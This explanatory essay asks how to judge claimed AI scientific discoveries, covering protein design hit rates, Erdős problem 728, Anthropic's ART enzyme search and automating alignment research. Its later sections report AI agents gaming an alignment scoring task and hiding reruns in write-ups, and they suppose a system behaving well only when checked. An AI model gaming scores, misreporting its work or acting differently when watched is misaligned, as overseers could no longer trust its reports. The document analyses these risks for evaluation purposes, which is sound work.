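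A report of a hit rate should therefore state how many designs the system generated and describe the filter. It should also include a comparison with designs from another source that went through the same filter and laboratory test. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the success is due to GPT-6.2 rather than the specialized models that wrote the sequences and helped select the candidates. OpenAI acknowledges that the original study of RFdiffusion, a specialized design model, reported higher hit rates, but adds that the rates depend on how strictly a team filters its designs and how it defines binding, so the older study does not show which system designs better proteins.

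The definition of binding matters because a laboratory test can detect very weak attachment or give a false positive. If 1% of useless candidates appeared to bind by mistake, 322 tests would produce about three false hits. Three false hits would hardly change the overall result, but they could matter for single targets, since the 35 hits included 18 for IL-17A and only one for TrkA. Retesting the one TrkA hit would be more useful than calculating the average more precisely.

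Hit rates also depend on how hard the task is. In a second experiment, GPT-6.2 proposed new sequences for small proteins that scientists already knew would bind. The designs succeeded in 75 of 88 cases (85%) for one target and 8 of 59 (14%) for another. When it redesigned the parts of some small antibodies that bind their target, 128 of 182 versions (70%) bound. This rate is not comparable with the 10.9% for new shapes, because the model started from antibodies that already worked. A suitable comparison would be how often the same antibodies still bind after simpler changes.

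UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* reports that some scientists also suspect such results partly reproduce proteins from the training data. As evidence against this, OpenAI cites two sequences that GPT-6.2 proposed for one new shape. They differed at 44 positions, and both showed signs of binding, which makes simple copying of a single protein less likely. Comparing every successful design with the closest known protein that binds the same target would be a more direct check.

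Joy Jiao, who leads OpenAI's life sciences research, says the work shows that the approach is possible but that key steps still need specialized systems. The laboratory test also measures only whether a protein attaches to its target. A protein can attach without changing the target's activity, so drug developers would next have to test whether it blocks the target, does not attach to other proteins and remains stable.

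## What a result says about the system that produced it

OpenAI's laboratory tests could not show how much GPT-6.2 contributed to the successful protein designs. The same problem arises whenever someone infers from a good result that the system that produced it is capable.

### Four premises

To get from "this result is good" to "this system can do science", one needs four further premises:

- the system did the work
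- the answer was not already available to it
- the success was not one of many unreported tries
- the ability carries over to other problems

The first three premises rule out ways for a weak system to get a good result. Suppose a capable system would solve a problem 90% of the time, a weak one would solve it 1% of the time, and a new system is equally likely to be either. If the new system solves the problem, the probability that it is capable rises to 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.01), or 99%. But if the training data contained the solution, so that even a weak system would produce it half the time, the probability rises only to 64%. The fourth premise matters for a different reason, which is that people who ask whether a system can do science usually want to know what it will do next.

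In 2025 Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, asked online for examples of language models producing insights not available anywhere else. The replies include a doubtful case for each premise.

The mathematicians Ghrist, Gould and Lopez described in an appendix how language models had helped with one of their papers. The models suggested an interesting conjecture and, without having seen the authors' proof of it, found a clearer one. But the models also wrote many wrong proofs, and the authors, who already knew the result was true, picked out the good one. The models therefore did only part of the work, as in the AI Scientist experiment, where people chose which papers to submit.

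Google's AI co-scientist gave a team of microbiologists five hypotheses about a question they had already answered in unpublished work, and one matched their answer. A participant in Demski's discussion then found an article reporting that the team had published a related finding earlier and had given it to the system. The system therefore had a large hint, though perhaps not the answer itself. Similarly, in the InnovationEval test, the newest models' training data probably included the human method.

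Demski's example was a rumour about a chemist who could not get one step of a synthesis to work. A language model explained what was probably going wrong and suggested a change that fixed it, and the chemist could not find the idea published anywhere. People pass on such stories because the suggestion worked. If 10,000 chemists asked for help and one suggestion in 1,000 worked by luck, there would be ten such stories.

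Google DeepMind's FunSearch used a language model to write millions of programs and kept improving the best ones. A few of the programs built a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line, larger than any found before. One participant objected that DeepMind could not keep running the system to get more theorems. DeepMind's later system AlphaEvolve improved on known results for several other problems, but a program could score each attempt at those too. The ability carried over to similar problems, which is narrower than a general ability to do science.

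### Erdős problem 728

In January 2026 mathematicians had to settle the first two premises in public. In *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, Sothanaphan (2026) calls problem 728 the first Erdős problem that people regarded as fully and autonomously solved by an AI system.

The problem, from a 1975 paper by Erdős and three colleagues, is to find how large *a* + *b* − *n* can be if *a*! × *b*! divides *n*! × (*a* + *b* − *n*)!, where *n*! means the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*. For example, *a* = 5, *b* = 3 and *n* = 6 work, because 5! × 3! = 720 divides 6! × 2! = 1,440, and *a* + *b* − *n* is 2. The problem has easy answers unless one limits the size of *a* and *b*, and the version on Bloom's website did not make clear what Erdős had intended.

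On 4 January Kevin Barreto announced a proof. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had supplied an informal argument, and Harmonic's Aristotle system had turned it into a Lean proof. People on the website's forum agreed that the proof solved only one version of the problem, and worked out which version Erdős probably meant. The next day Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to that version. The model answered yes, and on 6 January Aristotle produced a formal proof.

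The proof shows that the gap can be about any chosen multiple of log *n*, for infinitely many *n*. It takes *n* = 2*m*, *b* = *m* and *a* = *m* + *k*, which makes the gap *k*. The condition then becomes that the number of ways to choose *k* things from *m* + *k* divides the number of ways to choose *m* things from 2*m*. By a 19th-century theorem of Ernst Kummer, a prime *p* divides the second number as many times as there are carries in adding *m* to itself in base *p*. In the example, *m* is 3, or 11 in binary. Adding it to itself takes two carries, and the number of ways to choose 3 things from 6 is 20, which is divisible by 2 exactly twice. The proof therefore requires an *m* that produces many carries in every small prime base, while none of the next *k* numbers is divisible by an unusually high power of such a prime. A counting argument shows that, for any large *M*, some *m* between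 *M* and 2*M* meets both requirements.

Some people thought that the second proof depended on a mathematical observation by a human, which would mean that the AI systems had not solved the problem by themselves. Barreto explained that he had given the model no such observation, and Terence Tao vouched for this. KoishiChan, a forum member who had often found earlier solutions to problems that AI had supposedly solved, then searched the literature and found no earlier solution to this one.

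On 11 January, however, the mathematician Carl Pomerance wrote that he should be able to get a similar result by modifying a 2015 paper of his. That paper also used Kummer's theorem, but for a fixed *k* instead of one that grows with *n*. He soon wrote up the extension, with slightly stronger bounds than Sothanaphan then had. The result was new as far as anyone knows, but the method was close to one a specialist already had.

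It is fair to call the proof autonomous, but an exaggeration to call the whole project autonomous, because Barreto chose to pursue the problem and the forum decided which statement was worth proving. Sothanaphan does not report how many other problems Barreto had tried, so the third premise remains open. AI systems solved problems 729 and 401 within a week of the first success, but modified versions of the same argument solve both, so these results are weaker evidence for the fourth premise than they first appear.

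### The enzymes in the jumbo phages

The dispute over Anthropic's enzyme discovery is harder to settle, because much of the evidence is private. Anthropic writes in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (23 September 2026) that Claude found the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence against viruses, named after its repeated stretches of DNA, and it became the basis of modern gene editing.

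Scientists asked Claude to search public databases for interesting new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026) reports that about 950 agents examined more than 200,000 of these enzymes in 21 hours and narrowed some 3,500 candidate systems to 20. According to SMARTmania's *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco*, the instructions did not mention repeated DNA sequences. One agent sent another to inspect the DNA beside some unusual enzyme genes. The second agent read it as a plain string of letters, called the region spectacular in its log, then counted the repeats and compared them with known systems.

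Anthropic named the system ART. It consists of a reverse transcriptase, a partner gene and a row of 3 to 21 evenly spaced repeats, and it occurs in jumbo phages, unusually large viruses that infect bacteria. Scientists already knew about the reverse transcriptase. Later human-led experiments showed that the repeats produce short RNA molecules, as they do in CRISPR. But the spaces between the repeats are several times longer than in CRISPR, the genes for CRISPR's cutting proteins are missing, and nobody knows what ART does.

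A few days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he had found the same enzymes in 2022 and that his team called them "jumbotrons". The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, reports that he had shared drafts of his dissertation and of a paper about the enzymes with Claude. Anthropic described the array of RNA molecules and the associated protein as Claude's key contribution, but Mestre said his team had identified both more than a year earlier. His team had also analysed the same 2022 experiment that Anthropic's agents used as evidence. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, confirmed that many people in the field knew about the systems.

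Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. Mestre said in elDiarioAR's *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas* that he had no proof that Claude had drawn on his material. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, he says it is more plausible that the search involved much more prior knowledge and human direction than "autonomous discovery" suggests.

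Most of these statements are compatible. Anthropic's reply concerns published work, and Mestre's work was unpublished. If his account is right, as Shipman's remarks suggest, ART was not new to science. It could still have been new to Claude, which is what matters for judging the system.

Mestre doubts that the agents could have found the enzymes so quickly without help, because the enzymes are rare and their repeats are hard to distinguish from random DNA. But the agents processed about 210 million tokens, equivalent to roughly 160 million English words. Reading that much at 250 words a minute would take a person about five years of full-time work, so the speed is weak evidence of a leak.

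The suspicion that people steered the agents is harder to dismiss. Anthropic's scientists gave the agents five examples of reverse transcriptases but did not publish their exact prompts. In a blog post that Scripps News quotes, Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, points out that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists. An expert can make a search much easier by choosing good examples, even without mentioning repeats. Anthropic could settle much of this by publishing the prompts and full logs, or by having outsiders repeat the search with different examples.

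The third premise is also partly in doubt. Readers know how many candidates the agents rejected in this search. But Anthropic presents ART as an early result from one of its first research programmes, and outsiders cannot tell how many similar searches found nothing. The log is reasonable evidence that an agent can notice something it was not told to look for, which is part of science. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London calls this a real shift, but says most of the work lies between an "interesting pattern" and "useful knowledge"; ART has not completed that work.

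### From "ever" to "how often"

Demski had asked for examples because Cole Wyeth, another AI researcher, had written that language models had "never done anything important". He said they had proved no theorem that anyone cared about, written nothing that people would want to read a year later, and made no new connection in any science. Wyeth later said he was looking for conceptual knowledge, and that a proof of any open mathematical conjecture would count unless someone had invented the conjecture for the purpose.

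The results of 2026 clearly meet that standard. Mathematicians had wanted a proof of the local smoothing conjecture since 1991, and OpenAI's models found one. Demski's standard was lower. He asked only for an insight that helped a project and seemed absent from the training data. GPT-6 Astra's disproof of Erdős's 1931 conjecture about subset sums is a good example, because it beat the best construction in the literature. Wyeth changed his mind in 2026, when he conceded a bet about the pace of AI progress and wrote that he now thought very rapid progress more likely than not.

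Another participant thought that asking whether a model had *ever* had an insight was the wrong question, because even a random word generator would eventually produce one. The participant proposed asking instead whether a model can, by itself, both generate and recognize scientific insights at least as often as human scientists do. Wyeth agreed. Demski pointed out that this was quite different from the original claim that no model had ever had a scientific insight.

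The new standard is more useful, but it needs a unit, since "as often" could mean per attempt, per dollar or per year. The word "recognize" also matters a great deal. A model that produces 1,000 ideas a day, one of them excellent, has more excellent ideas than almost any scientist, but if it cannot tell which one is excellent, someone has to read all 1,000. Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia had this problem, because its own checker approved many more wrong answers than right ones. The 1,000 ideas may also be much alike. Bao and colleagues found this in models without a reasoning stage, which they described as a "hivemind".

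By this standard, the 2026 evidence differs by subject. Astra solved five of 68 hard Erdős conjectures, each worth a paper in a good journal. Few mathematicians solve five such problems in a year, so Astra may already exceed the human rate when people pose the questions and Lean checks the answers. Open-ended research has had no comparable success. The agents in the shadow evaluations wrote two papers that experts rejected, though newer models might do better. Nobody has measured how often human scientists have insights under the same conditions.

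Some sceptics apply a stricter test by asking whether the ideas themselves are new. By April 2026, a comment on *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform*, a page of short posts, had called the mathematics that models learned to do through reinforcement learning "conceptually stale". That description fit many solutions to Erdős problems, including the one to problem 728. It is harder to defend after the proof of local smoothing, which depended on a newly constructed differential equation.

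### Criteria for autonomous discovery

None of these standards requires a system to choose its own questions. Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, set a higher one, with ten criteria for an agent that discovers mathematics autonomously:

1. It works in a language that can express new theorems, proofs and concepts.
2. It produces proofs that others can verify.
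3. It can tell whether a theorem is new, meaning not easy to prove from what it already knows.
4. It proposes new theorems and proves them.
5. It proposes new definitions and concepts.
6. It selects a few of its proposals as especially interesting, and these are its discoveries.
7. It gives reasons for the selection, such as how much a theorem shortens other proofs.
8. It produces a research programme as well as proofs.
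9. Independent tests, including human judgement, support its choices.
10. When it adds its discoveries to its knowledge and starts again, it keeps making new ones.

To meet these criteria, an agent only has to go beyond its initial knowledge, not beyond human knowledge. So an evaluator could, in principle, teach an agent a small part of algebra and see which of the remaining ideas it finds. This would test the second premise directly, but it is difficult with a language model already trained on algebra textbooks.

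The solution to problem 728 meets the second criterion but is little evidence about the later ones, because people supplied the statement. The ART search is not mathematics, but it comes closer to the sixth and seventh because the agents chose 20 candidates and wrote reports explaining their choices. Neither case tests the tenth, which may be the most demanding because an agent with poor taste would fill its own library with dull theorems and then build on them. Barkeshli and colleagues also had leading language models rate several existing systems by the criteria, but these ratings could have the same weaknesses as other AI reviews.

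### Whether autonomy matters

Arguments about autonomy are a distraction when judging results. A chemist whose synthesis finally works has little reason to care whether the idea came from a model, a colleague or a forgotten paper. A theorem is no less true or useful because a person helped to find it, and the value of ART will depend on what the enzymes do.

Autonomy matters for forecasting what AI systems can do alone. If each good result takes a week of an expert's time to choose the question and sort the output, a laboratory with ten experts will get at most ten good results a week, whether it runs 100 agents or 100,000. If the agents don't need the experts, a thousand times as many agents might produce several hundred times as many results. The first ten papers could look the same in both cases. Finkelstein, who thinks AI agents are very good at "grunt work when orchestrated by experts",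 would expect experts' time to limit output in biology for now.

Asking whether a discovery belongs to the human or the machine can also make forecasts worse. A commenter in Demski's discussion argued that mathematicians often think up many half-baked ideas and reject most of them, and that a model can already supply some of the ideas while a person does the rejecting. If people give the human all the credit until the model can do everything, the model's gradual progress will look like a sudden jump. It is more informative to record who chose the question, who had the main idea and who spotted the errors.

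### Research without a quick outside check

These forecasts matter in practice for AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend, because some AI companies hope to hand much of this research to AI systems. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* describes an early trial by Anthropic. The task was to have a weak model teach a stronger one which of two chat replies was better. A score of 0 meant that the stronger model did no better than its teacher, and a score of 1 meant that it reached its full ability. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five more days, at a cost of about $18,000.

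The copies repeatedly tried to game the scoring. Their best method scored 0.94 on a new mathematics task but only 0.47 on a coding task, and it made no significant difference when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model. This is a failure of the method, and the same copies might have found a better one for Sonnet 4. But anyone who relied on the first score would have expected the method to work better than it did.

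A second test exposed the problem here, but some alignment research has no such test. For example, researchers cannot directly test an argument that a future system will not deceive its overseers, because the system does not exist yet. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating the output of such research from evaluating the process that produced it, and he considers conceptual arguments much harder to evaluate than experiments. In *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that slop, meaning flawed work that looks right to the people who then rely on it, is a more likely danger than sabotage.

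Wentworth's worry is a reason not to judge the output alone. The flaw in Stephen Hsu's physics paper got past the referees and several leading models. Physicists still found it because they could check the paper against established theory, and alignment has much less established theory.

Judging the process means reading the logs and sometimes examining the model's internals. In InnovationEval, the logs showed reruns that were hidden or barely mentioned in the write-ups. But a log may not show what a model memorized in training, and if developers penalize a model for suspicious remarks, it may learn to stop making them without changing what it does.

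People might also trust a system because of its record on work they could check. If experts examine 100 of its results and find no serious flaws, they can be 95% confident that the true rate of serious flaws is below about 3%. At a rate of 3%, 1,000 further results would still include about 30 with serious flaws. Applying this estimate to unchecked work also assumes that it is like the checked work, which may be false because a system could build a perfect record by behaving well only when it expects a check.

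Evaluators can partly prevent this by waiting until the system has finished, then choosing at random which results to examine in depth. This works for research that experts can check, even if slowly, such as an answer to the question an unpublished paper addresses. If nobody can check a result, how the system has handled disappointing results may be more informative than how often it has succeeded. The agents in the shadow evaluations dropped ambitious claims when the evidence went against them, whereas those in InnovationEval kept rerunning their experiments to get a better number.
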